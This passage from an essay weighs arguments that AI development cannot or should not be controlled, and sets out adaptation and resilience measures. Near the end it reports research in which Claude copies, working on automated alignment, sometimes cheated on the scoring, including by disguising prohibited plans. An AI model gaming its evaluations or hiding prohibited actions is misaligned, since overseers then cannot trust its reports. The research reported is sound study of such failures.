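The six-week delay is the clearest case in 2026 of a leading company slowing its main line of work on principle. It shows, on a small scale, that such a company can slow down and is willing to. Anthropic also seems to have been able to afford the delay. It was publicly traded by then, and Parekh reports that its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. One morning's share price is weak evidence, though, and investors may have been pleased that the delay was so short. Anthropic's waiting period is less than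 a quarter of the shortest one it wants the law to impose on everybody. This fits the assurance game, in which a company would accept a long wait if its rivals waited too, but risks only a short one alone. Neither Anthropic's waiting period nor the proposed law would bind a laboratory in China.

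## Whether a lack of control justifies doing nothing

Suppose AI development cannot be controlled. The principle that best supports doing nothing about AI risk is "ought implies can", usually credited to Immanuel Kant, which holds that people have a duty to do something only if they can do it. Nobody has a duty to prevent earthquakes, because nobody can, and if nobody can stop AI research, nobody has a duty to stop it either.

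A government that can't prevent earthquakes can still enforce building codes, and its citizens will blame it if it doesn't. Being unable to do something removes only the duty to do that thing. Someone who can't control AI development may still have a duty to help with adaptation if they can. Adaptation means reducing the harm a capability does once it exists.

People also say "can't" when they mean "won't". No single person can stop AI research or hold an election, but elections happen because many people each do a small part. A rescue team has to dig even if it can't tell whether anyone is alive under the rubble, so uncertainty about success doesn't by itself excuse doing nothing. People can also nearly always refuse to take part. An engineer who can't stop a project can resign from it, so "ought implies can" doesn't help her decide whether to resign.

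### The idle argument

Cicero describes a similar argument for doing nothing in *On Fate*, which the Logic Museum website reproduces in Latin and English. If fate has already decided whether you will recover from an illness, the outcome will be the same whether or not you call a doctor, so there is no point in calling one. Ancient philosophers named this the idle argument, because anyone who accepted it would never do anything. Cicero adds that the same argument can be made without fate, starting from the premise that the sentence "you will recover" has either always been true or always been false.

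The argument is that the doctor makes no difference in any of the possible cases. Reasoning case by case is sound when the choice doesn't affect which case is real. Carrying an umbrella, for example, doesn't affect the weather, but calling a doctor can affect whether a patient recovers. If 90% of patients who see a doctor recover, compared with 60% of equally ill patients who don't see one, it is better to call a doctor, even if fate has already settled each patient's outcome.

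Chrysippus, who led the Stoic school in the third century BC, believed in fate but rejected the idle argument. He distinguished simple facts from complex ones. If Socrates is fated to die on a certain day, he will die that day whatever he does. But if Laius is fated to father Oedipus, he must first sleep with a woman, and Milo can't wrestle at Olympia without an opponent. In complex cases, fate settles the means as well as the result, so calling the doctor is as much a part of fate as recovering.

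A determinist about AI might treat "somebody will build human-level AI" as a simple fact, like the day of Socrates's death. But "somebody will build it and no catastrophe will follow" is a complex fact, because it depends on what engineers and governments do beforehand. Russell takes a similar position, in that he doubts anyone will end progress in AI and works on how to design it.

Carneades, a later philosopher, disliked Chrysippus's reply. He argued that if fate caused everything, nothing would be in our power, but something is in our power, so fate doesn't cause everything. Drago answers Mechanize similarly, by denying that the course of technology is fixed. Chrysippus's reply has the advantage of working even if the determinists are right.

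Someone who thinks AI is beyond control can fairly object that they don't believe in fate. They claim only that no intervention would work in this case, just as some diseases have no effective treatment. But a doctor who calls a disease untreatable must have tried the treatments or have a good reason to expect each of them to fail, and the same standard applies to this claim about AI.

### Futility arguments

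The economist Albert Hirschman studied arguments made since the French Revolution against equal rights, votes for the masses and the welfare state. In the lecture *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric*, Hirschman (1988) traced most of them to three claims. The futility thesis is that a reform will change nothing important, the perversity thesis is that it will produce the opposite of what the reformers want, and the jeopardy thesis is that it will endanger something valuable that people have already achieved. In the 1991 book that grew out of the lecture, quoted in Memex's *Reactionary rhetoric*, he describes futility as the claim that reforms fail to "make a dent".

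"You can't control research" is a futility argument. Hirschman thought that opponents of a popular goal usually endorse it, sincerely or not, and attack the means instead. This is close to what Russell calls deflection. Hirschman also thought that futility and perversity arguments appeal to people because they are simple, while the argument that a reform costs too much convinces fewer people because it requires comparing very different costs and benefits.

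Albert Hirschman pointed out that futility and perversity are hard to argue together, since a reform can't both have no effect and make things worse. People sometimes make both arguments about AI, saying that regulation can't slow it down and that regulation would hand the lead to China. Both statements can be true if regulation would slow American companies but not the world as a whole. But anyone who reconciles them this way has conceded that a government can slow the leading developers. The remaining dispute is over whether slowing them would do more good than harm.

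Hirschman didn't think only conservatives made these arguments. In a passage from the book quoted on the blog swellsville77, he calls the doctrine that every society must pass through the same stages a "close relative" of the futility thesis. He was thinking of Marx, but the technology tree that Barnett and colleagues describe is also related to that thesis.

Putting an argument in a category doesn't refute it. Critics of the Clipper chip predicted that it would be futile, and they were right. Hirschman advised that the risks of both action and inaction should be "canvassed, assessed, and guarded against", as quoted in *The Rhetoric of Reaction* on Kris Yotam's wiki. He added that the worst isn't always certain to happen, a caution that applies both to predictions that AI will kill everyone and to predictions that its regulators will become tyrants.

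### When control is partial

Katja Grace, a co-founder of AI Impacts, suspects that much of the discussion treats control over AI as all or nothing, even though few people think governments have either complete control or none. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) describes a habit of treating any force that isn't zero as if it were unlimited. People count a delay as no delay if it can't last forever, and call a rule worthless if it won't stop every dangerous project. They treat the profits from AI as irresistible and any finite penalty as nothing. Grace calls this a weak guess and allows that it may be unfair.

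Grace was writing mainly for people who already feared AI. Many of them had spent years trying to work out how to build a safe superintelligence, yet dismissed slowing down AI as too ambitious. She thinks this was a double standard. She counts measures short of a worldwide ban as slowing down. For example, researchers can decline to work on the systems they consider most dangerous, and laboratories can agree in advance on conditions under which they would stop.

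Holding back doesn't always require a treaty, either. Grace observes that almost nobody eats sand, and no authority has to enforce this, because people know that sand is bad to eat. If developers came to believe that a certain kind of AI would probably kill them, most would avoid building it for the same reason. Many developers disagree about the danger, though, and this wouldn't restrain them.

Restraint can also last a long time without being permanent. Grace gives the example of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. American regulators banned human trials of these vaccines from the 1970s until the 2000s. Whether or not the ban was wise, the fact that it ended doesn't mean it made no difference.

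To see what a limited delay could be worth, suppose there is a 10% chance that AI causes a catastrophe, and each extra year of safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk. A delay of two years then brings the risk down to

10% × 0.9² = 8.1%

If the research achieves nothing, the risk stays at 10%, but if the catastrophe happens, everyone will have had two more years of life.

Many measures might work, might do nothing or might backfire. Take the same 10% risk and a law with a 20% chance of cutting it by a quarter, a 10% chance of raising it by a quarter and a 70% chance of having no effect. A quarter of the risk is 2.5 percentage points, so on average the law lowers the risk by

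0.2 × 2.5 − 0.1 × 2.5 = 0.25 percentage points

Although the law fails to help four times out of five, it is still better than nothing if it is cheap enough. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, reducing its probability by 0.25 percentage points would save 20 million lives on average. A law that cost the world $1 trillion would then cost $50,000 per life saved, far less than rich countries routinely spend to prevent a death. But if the original risk were 0.01% instead of 10%, the same law would cost $50 million per life saved, and the money would do more good elsewhere.

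The chance of backfiring decides whether the law reduces the risk at all:

| Chance of cutting the risk by a quarter | Chance of raising it by a quarter | Average change in a 10% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | Down 0.5 points |
| 20% | 10% | Down 0.25 points |
| 20% | 20% | None |
| 20% | 30% | Up 0.25 points |

The size of the backfire also matters. If the law might raise the risk by half instead of a quarter, a 10% chance of that would cancel the whole benefit. A critic who shows that a law will probably have no effect has therefore proved much less than one who shows that it is likely to backfire. Nobody knows these probabilities accurately, and a modest error could change whether the law is expected to help or harm. That uncertainty is a good reason to prefer measures that have few ways of making things worse, such as protecting whistleblowers, but a poor reason to do nothing about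 a risk that may be as high as 10%.

### If I don't do it, someone else will

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told the *New York Times* that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have" (Fortune, 2023). This is the replaceability claim, that refusing to do the work changes nothing because someone else will do it. The claim can be true of each researcher even if governments could stop all of them together.

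Bernard Williams gave philosophers their standard example in 1973. George, a chemist with young children, can't find work. An older colleague offers him a job at a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but the colleague tells him that if he refuses, the job will go to another chemist who has no such scruples and will pursue the research with more zeal.

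Someone who judges actions only by their results will probably tell George to take the job, since his family will be better off and the weapons will be developed more slowly. Williams thought this conclusion was too hasty. He held that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what other people do, and that it isn't absurd for George to refuse to spend his working life on something he thinks is wrong. Many people who worry about AI face George's choice when a leading laboratory offers them a job. But neither answer recommends doing nothing, because George either refuses the work or takes it in order to slow it down.

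Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in a 1975 paper, "It makes no difference whether or not I do it". He imagined a hundred armed bandits raiding a village where a hundred people are each about to eat a bowl of a hundred beans. If each bandit took one villager's lunch, each would have harmed somebody. Instead, each takes one bean from every bowl. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit claims to have harmed nobody, yet everyone goes hungry. Glover concluded that when harm is a matter of degree, each person is responsible for a share of the total, even if that share is too small to notice. On this view, a thousand engineers who each bring a dangerous system forward by nine hours share responsibility for bringing it forward by about a year.

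This answers someone who says their contribution is too small to matter. It doesn't fully answer someone who would immediately be replaced if they refused. Glover, who gave great weight to consequences, accepted that being replaceable is sometimes a sound excuse. A person who relies on that excuse should still count side effects, such as the example that refusing would set for colleagues.

Some AI researchers are harder to replace than others. Prospect's *An AI-enabled world isn't inevitable* (2025) reports that Altman claimed in 2025 that Meta was offering his employees signing bonuses of $100 million. He was complaining about a competitor, so the figure may be exaggerated, but companies don't offer anything close to that to people they could easily replace. A junior programmer has a stronger case for saying that someone else would do the work anyway.

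The excuse that somebody else would have done the work is weaker for Hinton than for most people. He kept working on neural networks, the kind of system behind modern AI, through decades when most researchers had given up on them. Somebody else would probably have made them work eventually, but perhaps years later. Hinton seems to admit that the excuse is weak by calling it "the normal excuse". He applied it to work he had already done. He did not infer from it that he should do nothing next, and he gave the interview to warn people.

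Joseph Rotblat, a physicist on the American atomic bomb project, faced George's choice in real life. He joined because he feared that Germany would build a bomb first, and left in late 1944 after learning that the Germans had given up. The project carried on without him, so as a physicist he was replaceable. He later helped found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed arms control, and he shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with the organization. It is much harder to argue that somebody else would have done his arms control work.

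### Unstoppable, desirable and urgent

Some people say that AI can't be stopped when they mean that nobody should stop it, or that everyone should hurry. In *The inevitability fetish*, jodi7768 complains that talk of inevitability confuses these claims, and points out that death is inevitable too, yet doctors try to postpone it and only a monster would want to spread it as fast as possible. The essay is a polemic against technology billionaires, but a reader who admires them could accept the distinction. The columnist in Prospect describes an earlier mistake, in which people hear that a future full of AI is possible, conclude that it is inevitable and never ask whether they want it.

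The claim that AI can't be stopped supports hastening it only if sooner is better, as Barnett and colleagues recognise. But if people can bring AI forward by working harder on it, they can also delay it by working less. Slowing down is harder, because one rich company can speed up the whole field by itself, while slowing the field takes most of the leading companies. This shows that restraint is difficult, but the argument for doing nothing requires it to be impossible.

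### Whether the belief makes itself true

Some predictions help bring about what they predict. If depositors expect a bank to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Hirschman gives a political example. In the decades around 1900, many writers disparaged democracy, mostly without proposing anything in its place. He thinks they share the blame for democracy's collapse in Italy and Germany between the wars, and calls the episode history's most striking self-fulfilling prophecy.

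A belief that AI can't be stopped could work in the same way through rivals, investors or voters. Researchers have studied the effect on rivals most. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) treated talk of a race as a separate danger from an actual race. Either could encourage developers to neglect safety, and either could raise the risk of conflict. According to a summary by the AI Now Institute, the dangers they identified include cyberattacks on a rival's projects and attacks on the people who work there. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) agrees that a race makes precautions and cooperation less likely, whether it is real or "a mere narrative", and adds that a real one had long since begun.

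Later work applies this to the United States and China. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes an argument that the race between the two countries began as a fiction, promoted mostly by Western speakers, many of whom stand to profit from it. On this view, the real race is between American companies. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that even if China isn't racing now, it may feel compelled to start if the story becomes widely believed. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes a self-fulfilling cycle in which competitive rhetoric justifies the behaviour that makes each side insecure, while technology companies play up the fear to avoid regulation.

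There is some evidence that the belief has affected policy. The same paper on the three doctrines quotes journalists who recalled from private conversations that President Biden's senior officials judged every move on AI by whether it would keep China from winning. This shows that the officials believed in a race, but not that the race would have been slower if they hadn't. China had its own reasons to invest in AI, and in 2017 it announced its ambition to lead the field.

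The Cold War provides a clearer case. In the 1960 election campaign, Kennedy warned that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles. Satellite photographs soon showed that it had only a handful, fewer than the United States. The Americans still deployed a thousand Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union spent the rest of the decade catching up. The false belief made the American build-up easier to justify, though it wasn't the only cause. If AI developers are playing an assurance game, a false rumour could start a race that nobody wanted.

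Calling AI inevitable may affect investors too. jodi7768 argues that technology companies have to call it inevitable because otherwise they couldn't raise the money to build it. That is plausible, but belief and money aren't always enough to make a prediction come true. Many people believed Hinton in 2016 when he said machines would soon replace radiologists, and they did not.

If voters think resistance is hopeless, they may not ask politicians for anything. Surveys suggest that Americans want slower progress but don't expect to get it. In February 2026, the Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19% thought the pace was about right and 2% thought it was too slow. In an Ipsos survey a month later, cited in Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026), 66% agreed that AI development needed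 to slow down and 76% felt that people needed to keep up with it. If the same people answered both questions, at least 42% agreed with both.

The Future of Life Institute's *Advanced AI Survey Analysis* (2025) reports that 30% of Americans thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, but very few thought that nobody ever would. Half expected developers to build expert-level AI with minimal safeguards. The institute campaigns against superintelligence, but this is unlikely to be the finding it wanted.

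None of these surveys included a direct question about whether AI development can be slowed. The closest was a Fox News question about whether the federal government can properly regulate AI. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 39% were confident it could in 2023 and 36% in 2026. The decline is small enough to be sampling error, but confidence was low both times. The polls show that most people who expect advanced AI haven't concluded that they should welcome it, but they don't show whether resignation has made anyone less politically active.

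### The case for leaving AI alone

The best arguments against intervening in AI development don't depend on the claim that it can't be controlled. People who make them usually assume that governments could do something about AI, but think the downsides would be too great.

In April 2000, Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, started a well-known debate about what people would have to sacrifice to control dangerous technologies with an article in *Wired*, "Why the future doesn't need us". He feared engineered organisms, microscopic machines and intelligent robots because they might all be able to copy themselves. He proposed relinquishment, or giving up the most dangerous technologies and even the search for some kinds of knowledge. He accepted that checking this would require inspections on an unprecedented scale, which would conflict with privacy and trade secrets.

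Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions had first alarmed Joy, replied that giving up whole fields of research would require a totalitarian government, deprive sick people of cures, and push the work underground, where the least responsible people would end up with all the expertise. But Kurzweil accepted narrower limits, such as a rule against building machines that can copy themselves in the wild. In 2005 he and Joy wrote a newspaper article condemning the American government for publishing the genome of the 1918 influenza virus. They disagreed about how much to control, but both thought some control was possible and worth having.

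In "The vulnerable world hypothesis" (2019), Bostrom compared inventing to drawing balls from an urn, in which a black ball stands for a technology that destroys the civilization that discovers it. He asked what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb by passing an electric current through metal between two sheets of glass. If a single person could destroy a city, he argued, a society might have to watch everyone all the time to survive. He described a device that each person would wear around the neck, with cameras and microphones whose output computers would check for signs of bomb-making. Bostrom didn't recommend building this system, and he warned that a tyrant could use it.

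Controlling AI doesn't require watching people yet, because inspectors can watch data centres instead. But as AI methods improve, a government enforcing the same limit for decades might have to watch small offices and homes. How much privacy people lose therefore depends on how long the control has to last. Abuse of power could be a problem sooner, because officials who can switch off anyone's cluster of chips can favour their friends. A government trying to prevent an AI dictatorship could also build some of the tools a dictator would need.

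Controls can do harm even if they fail. When the United States banned alcohol in the 1920s, millions of people kept drinking, and the trade enriched gangsters. A critic of AI regulation can likewise argue that it would both fail and do harm. This is the strongest way to use the claim that AI development can't be controlled, because it doesn't depend on the assumption that a futile law is automatically a bad one. But the critic then has to estimate the harm, which would be very different for a reporting rule than for a worldwide inspectorate.

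Another objection, which Grace attributes to Scott Alexander, is that campaigners would mainly slow down the United States and its most careful companies, so that worse people would win. Grace tested this with a simple model in which one developer is racing and spends nothing on safety. An unsafe AI has a 7% chance of causing doom and a further 7% chance of locking in something mediocre. A second, careful developer can either race too, with an even chance of winning, or spend everything on safety and certainly lose. In that second case, the racer still gets half the benefit of the careful developer's safety work. Even a safe AI has a 5% chance of turning out badly in the racer's hands.

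If using half the safety work halves the danger, giving up the race cuts the chance of doom or lock-in from 14% to 7%. It also means that the racer always wins instead of winning half the time, but this adds only about two percentage points to the chance of a bad outcome. So the careful developer does better by giving up the race. With these numbers, racing becomes the better choice only if the racer uses less than about a sixth of the safety work. Grace concludes that it is far from obvious whether to race, and that people are too quick to assume they should.

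A delay might also store up a sudden jump. Suppose governments forbid larger training runs for three years but do nothing about chips or research. If methods become three times as efficient each year and computing power per dollar grows 1.3-fold, then by the end the same budget buys

(3 × 1.3)³ ≈ 59

times as much effective computation. Developers could use all of it at once, and people would have less time to notice and correct problems than if progress had been gradual. The jump would be smaller in practice, because researchers find many improvements by running large experiments. If research stopped too and only chips improved, the factor would be 1.3³, or about 2.2. Governments could reduce it further by limiting chip production or by lifting the ban in stages. The jump is therefore a good objection to a badly designed pause, and a weaker one to pauses in general.

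Finally, people would have to wait for whatever good AI can do. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent 1% of those deaths, a year's delay would cost 600,000 lives. With eight billion people alive, a delay would make up for that if it lowered the chance of human extinction by

600,000 ÷ 8 billion = 0.0075 percentage points

If AI could prevent half of all deaths, a one-year delay would have to lower the risk by 0.375 percentage points to be worth it. A law that delays AI by a year and lowers the risk by 0.25 points on average would not meet that threshold, though it would easily be worth it in the first case. This calculation counts only people alive now. Grace remarks that waiting a little longer hardly matters to future generations but could mean death for people who would otherwise have lived to see the cures. Someone who cares equally about future generations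 would accept a much longer delay for the same reduction in risk.

Regulation postpones the benefits of AI only to the extent that it delays AI. Someone who believes that nobody can delay AI therefore can't consistently object that regulation will keep cures from the sick.

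## What can be done without controlling research

Even someone who thinks that nobody can delay AI can prepare for it. Narayanan and Kapoor take roughly this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect powerful models to spread, so they want governments to strengthen the defenses of anything a criminal would use such a model to attack, and to stop trying to limit who has the models.

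They reject the policy they call nonproliferation. They doubt that anyone can enforce it while training keeps getting cheaper, and they think it would do harm by creating single points of failure. If most products ran on a few companies' models, one flaw in a model would expose them all, much as worms spread through the world's Windows computers in the 2000s. A country that relied on secrecy would have little other protection when a model leaked. Only employees of those few companies would have the deep access to models that safety research requires.

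Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that training models to refuse harmful requests will help much, and they give phishing as an example. A thief who wants to trick an employee into revealing a password may ask a model to summarize her public profiles and then write her a persuasive email. Marketers make the same requests, so the model can't tell the two apart. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training work against phishing whether a person or a model wrote the message. The argument is weaker for requests that hardly any honest person makes, such as how to make a particular virus more contagious, though Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop such an attacker when he tries to buy materials.

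Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience instead, and most of their measures would be useful however AI develops. Governments would protect the free press and other institutions that AI may weaken, hire people who understand the technology, and pay for research on how criminals actually use it. They would also set up early warning systems and encourage software companies to use AI to find flaws in their own software. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour competition and open models because these give defenders good tools, but they admit that these policies could make a superintelligent machine harder to control.

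They refuse to choose policies by estimating the chance of a catastrophe. They think nobody can estimate it meaningfully, because there are no similar past events to count and no reliable model to calculate from. They prefer policies that do some good even if the beliefs behind them turn out to be wrong. This rule is sensible for cheap measures but less helpful for expensive ones, since someone who won't estimate a risk can't say how much it is worth paying to reduce it.

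*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, their 2026 sequel from the Knight First Amendment Institute, offers a precedent from computer security. Fuzzers, programs that bombard software with unexpected input until something breaks, have long found more flaws than any person could, and anyone can download them. They became mainly a tool for defenders, who know their own systems better than attackers do. But for a while in the early days of the internet, fifteen-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites.

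The sequel also explains why governments neglect resilience. A president can restrict an AI company with one order, but protecting hospitals and power grids takes legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, which the American government handles badly. The main practical weakness of Kapoor and Narayanan's own proposal is that a government unable to manage ordinary policymaking may find resilience as hard to achieve as the restrictions they consider unenforceable.

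### Avoidance, defence and remedy

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path from a new capability to the damage it does into five steps: someone develops the capability, it reaches users, one of them uses it dangerously, that use does some initial harm, and the harm leads to wider damage. Restrictions target the first two steps. Adaptation targets the last three, on the assumption that the first two will happen. It can make dangerous use harder or riskier (avoidance), stop that use from causing harm (defence), or limit the damage afterwards (remedy).

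Suppose criminals use AI to send convincing emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer, hoping to steal weapon designs and sell them to a foreign government. The company can hide its employees' contact details so that the criminals can't easily email them. It can train staff to recognize such emails and let very few people open the most sensitive files. It can also keep false documents on its servers so that the buyer won't know which designs to trust.

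The effects of these measures multiply. If criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 10% succeed and each success costs $1 million, the yearly loss is

1,000 × 0.1 × $1 million = $100 million

If the company halves the number of attempted attacks, the share that succeed and the cost of each successful attack, the loss falls to $12.5 million. Together, three mediocre measures can reduce the loss as much as a single measure that stops seven out of eight attacks.

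Bernardi and colleagues propose adaptation alongside restrictions. They compare this to climate policy, in which governments cut emissions and also prepare for the warming they fail to prevent, and they cite an estimate that 27% of climate spending goes to preparation. They also warn that adaptation can be slow. Societies took decades to do much about smoking after people widely understood that it was harmful.

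Liability, which makes a company pay for the harm it causes, can discourage carelessness and compensate victims. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the cause of a harm is often uncertain and that fear of lawsuits can hold back useful products. Liability also works badly for catastrophes, because a company can't pay more than it has. If a firm worth $50 billion runs a 1% risk of doing $1 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $10 billion, but the firm's own expected loss is only $500 million.

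Incident reports help others learn what to defend against. The AI Incident Database draws on news stories, so what it contains depends on what journalists choose to cover.

### A few months' head start

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, thinks a single attack with AI's help could kill thousands or even millions of people. But in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she doubts that governments can indefinitely keep terrorists from getting the necessary AI capabilities, because the cost of reproducing them falls so fast. She compares the problem to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to worry about anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of it.

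Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when people can clearly see that attackers will soon have a dangerous capability and when that capability becomes common. Governments can lengthen this buffer by forecasting capabilities earlier or by delaying their spread.

A company might find that its new model can discover and exploit serious flaws in widely used software. On AISI's cyber tests, open-weight models match closed ones after four to seven months, so criminals would then be able to download a similar model. Until then, the company could let defenders use its own model.

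In April 2026, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners in a programme called Project Glasswing. According to its May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. By then they were finding flaws faster than people could check, report and fix them.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) called the data fishy because the partners had patched almost none of the flaws and Anthropic wouldn't release the details. The programme was less than two months old, so the lack of patches is less surprising than he suggests. But he also denies that Mythos is better at finding flaws than other models. If he is right, restricting Mythos gave defenders less of a head start than the test results imply.

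Fixing flaws takes longer than finding them. According to *SoK*, a review of the evidence on AI and software flaws (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), people who find a flaw commonly give the software's maintainers 90 days to fix it before publishing the details. Users then have to install the fix, which can take more than six months to reach 90% of machines in large organizations. A flaw found in month 0 may therefore still be present on a tenth of machines in month 9, two to five months after criminals get the model.

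To estimate how many machines are exposed when the criminals get it, suppose the fix is ready in month 3 and the share of machines without it then shrinks at a steady rate, reaching 10% after six months. If open models catch up in month 4, the share is

0.1^(1/6) ≈ 68%

and if they catch up in month 7, it is

0.1^(4/6) ≈ 22%

The fix can also show attackers where to look, as when GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks.

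Some defenders can finish in time. A cloud company can repair its own servers within days, and most browsers update themselves. But a hospital with old equipment or a school with no security staff will probably still be exposed in month 7. The 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay lists both among places with weak defences, along with power grids and small government agencies.

Lbath and colleagues found that the number of disclosed flaws more than doubled in 2026, and that reports of severe flaws that had existed for a decade or more became several times as common. But they found no noticeable change so far in the time from report to fix or from disclosure to attack. Maintainers seem to have coped better than many feared, though the records can't include attacks that nobody has noticed.

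The lag between two model releases also differs from the time an attacker has to wait. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) distinguishes between how long sophisticated attackers need to replace a restricted model and how long defenders need, and concludes that the evidence doesn't establish either. A spy agency may have its own model or steal one, while a small hospital waits for its software supplier. Restricting a model could then delay the hospital more than the spies. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic promised to widen access and shift its support from finding flaws towards getting fixes installed.

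Whether the danger passes depends partly on whether software runs out of flaws. Lbath and colleagues cite one study that found no clear sign of this in mature software and another that found a decline in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had audited it for years. A few months' delay at the right time could cover much of the worst period if flaws run out, but otherwise each new model will restart the race.

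### Building protective technology first

Defenders would need less time if better tools were ready before a dangerous capability arrived. This is the aim of differential technological development, the idea Drago used to argue against Mechanize. A government can pay for vaccines or secure software without its rivals' consent.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, has turned this idea into a collection of project proposals, *The Launch Sequence*. Its foreword argues that early choices strongly affect which AI capabilities arrive first, so well-aimed investments could make a defence available before the attack it is meant to stop. One precedent is Operation Warp Speed, the American effort to speed up COVID-19 vaccine development by guaranteeing a market and streamlining regulation. IFP says the effort produced a vaccine in nine months, more than ten times as fast as usual.

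IFP wants to choose projects by predicting where AI will improve fastest, which is usually where data are plentiful and a computer can quickly check an answer. In cybersecurity, the same advances help attackers and defenders, and both can use them quickly, so accelerating defence may be enough. It may not be enough in parts of biology, because a terrorist might use AI to design a virus, and a pandemic can spread faster than people can distribute vaccines or install ultraviolet lamps that kill airborne germs. IFP also supports restrictions to reduce this danger, such as requiring companies that sell made-to-order DNA to check each sequence and customer.

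Sometimes it is better to wait. Engineers can prove mathematically that a program meets its specification, but doing this for all the software in critical infrastructure would be extremely expensive today. AI may soon make it affordable. IFP would prepare by fixing the government purchasing rules that would otherwise delay the new software.

IFP criticizes the original form of differential technological development for considering only the dangers of new technology. It cites a list of achievable medical technologies, such as a tuberculosis vaccine for adults, that would together save about 3.6 million lives a year but probably won't exist within five years. Markets may neglect these technologies, as they do defences, because whoever pays for them captures little of the benefit.

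The programme depends on distinguishing protective technologies from dangerous ones, but many are both. For example, a model that finds software flaws helps whoever uses it first, attacker or defender, and it helps defenders only if they can fix the flaws.

### Safety research

A university or company can look for ways to make models behave as people intend even if every other developer is racing. AI can now do some of this work. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested how well it does. They later changed the title to *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, which fits the result better.

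Researchers asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, one at a time. These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). Five copies of Claude worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. Each copy read earlier research, proposed a training method and trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the result on three to five tests, and the copies shared their findings before trying again.

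The score on each test was the share of the gap between the original model and a perfect result that the method closed. Chen and colleagues combined the scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes a root. Suppose a method closes 80% of the gap on two tests and none of it on a third:

Ordinary average: (0.8 + 0.8 + 0) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.53

Geometric mean: (0.8 × 0.8 × 0)^(1/3) = 0

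Claude therefore had to make progress on every test. The rules also forbade it to copy its own behaviour into the small model or train the model on test questions. The researchers rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

According to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, Claude closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the behaviour. The best methods also worked on tests Claude had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the behaviours, and Claude beat the best human idea for all seven after about six hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while Claude's result was the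 best of roughly 150 attempts. Claude cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for the human researchers.

In a more realistic trial, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not had most of its alignment training. Within about 60 hours, and using only about 2,400 training examples, it closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. Needing so little time and data could matter in a race. In Grace's model, a careful developer's safety work helps only to the extent that a reckless developer uses it, and a developer in a hurry is more likely to adopt something that takes a few days.

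All of this relied on existing tests and auditing tools. Nobody can write a test for a failure they haven't thought of, and some failures may appear only when a model works for days. The researchers also didn't check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training. They caught Claude cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Usually it resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance, but sometimes it disguised a plan that the rules prohibited. None of the methods they reported came from cheating, though they note that a model trying harder to evade detection could do more damage.

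*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI could unintentionally produce convincing but badly mistaken safety research. The hardest task is judging whether all the evidence together shows that a new system is safe. No test gives the answer, and people often judge such questions poorly. Training an AI to produce research that people approve of therefore leaves the mistakes they are least likely to notice, and copies of one model tend to miss the same mistakes. In most sciences, later experiments expose such mistakes, but a company that wrongly trusts a dangerous system may not get the chance to run any.

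### Where adaptation is weakest

No remedy works against harm that nobody can undo, and even an excellent defence may not be enough. Suppose terrorists make 1,000 attempts over the years to start a deadly pandemic, and defences stop 99.9% of attempts. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The same defence would be excellent against phishing. Narayanan and Kapoor would rely on restricting materials and equipment, which an attacker also needs skill to use. These two barriers should keep the number of serious attempts far below 1,000, but a single success could still cause irreparable harm.

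Some attacks also take less work than defending against them. An intruder needs only one unprotected machine, while defenders have to protect them all. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI currently favours defenders in cybersecurity because they can search their own software first. They therefore think restricting the technology would be counterproductive unless the balance changes. The patching example suggests that defenders can find flaws long before attackers do and still lose that lead while they wait for users to install the fixes.

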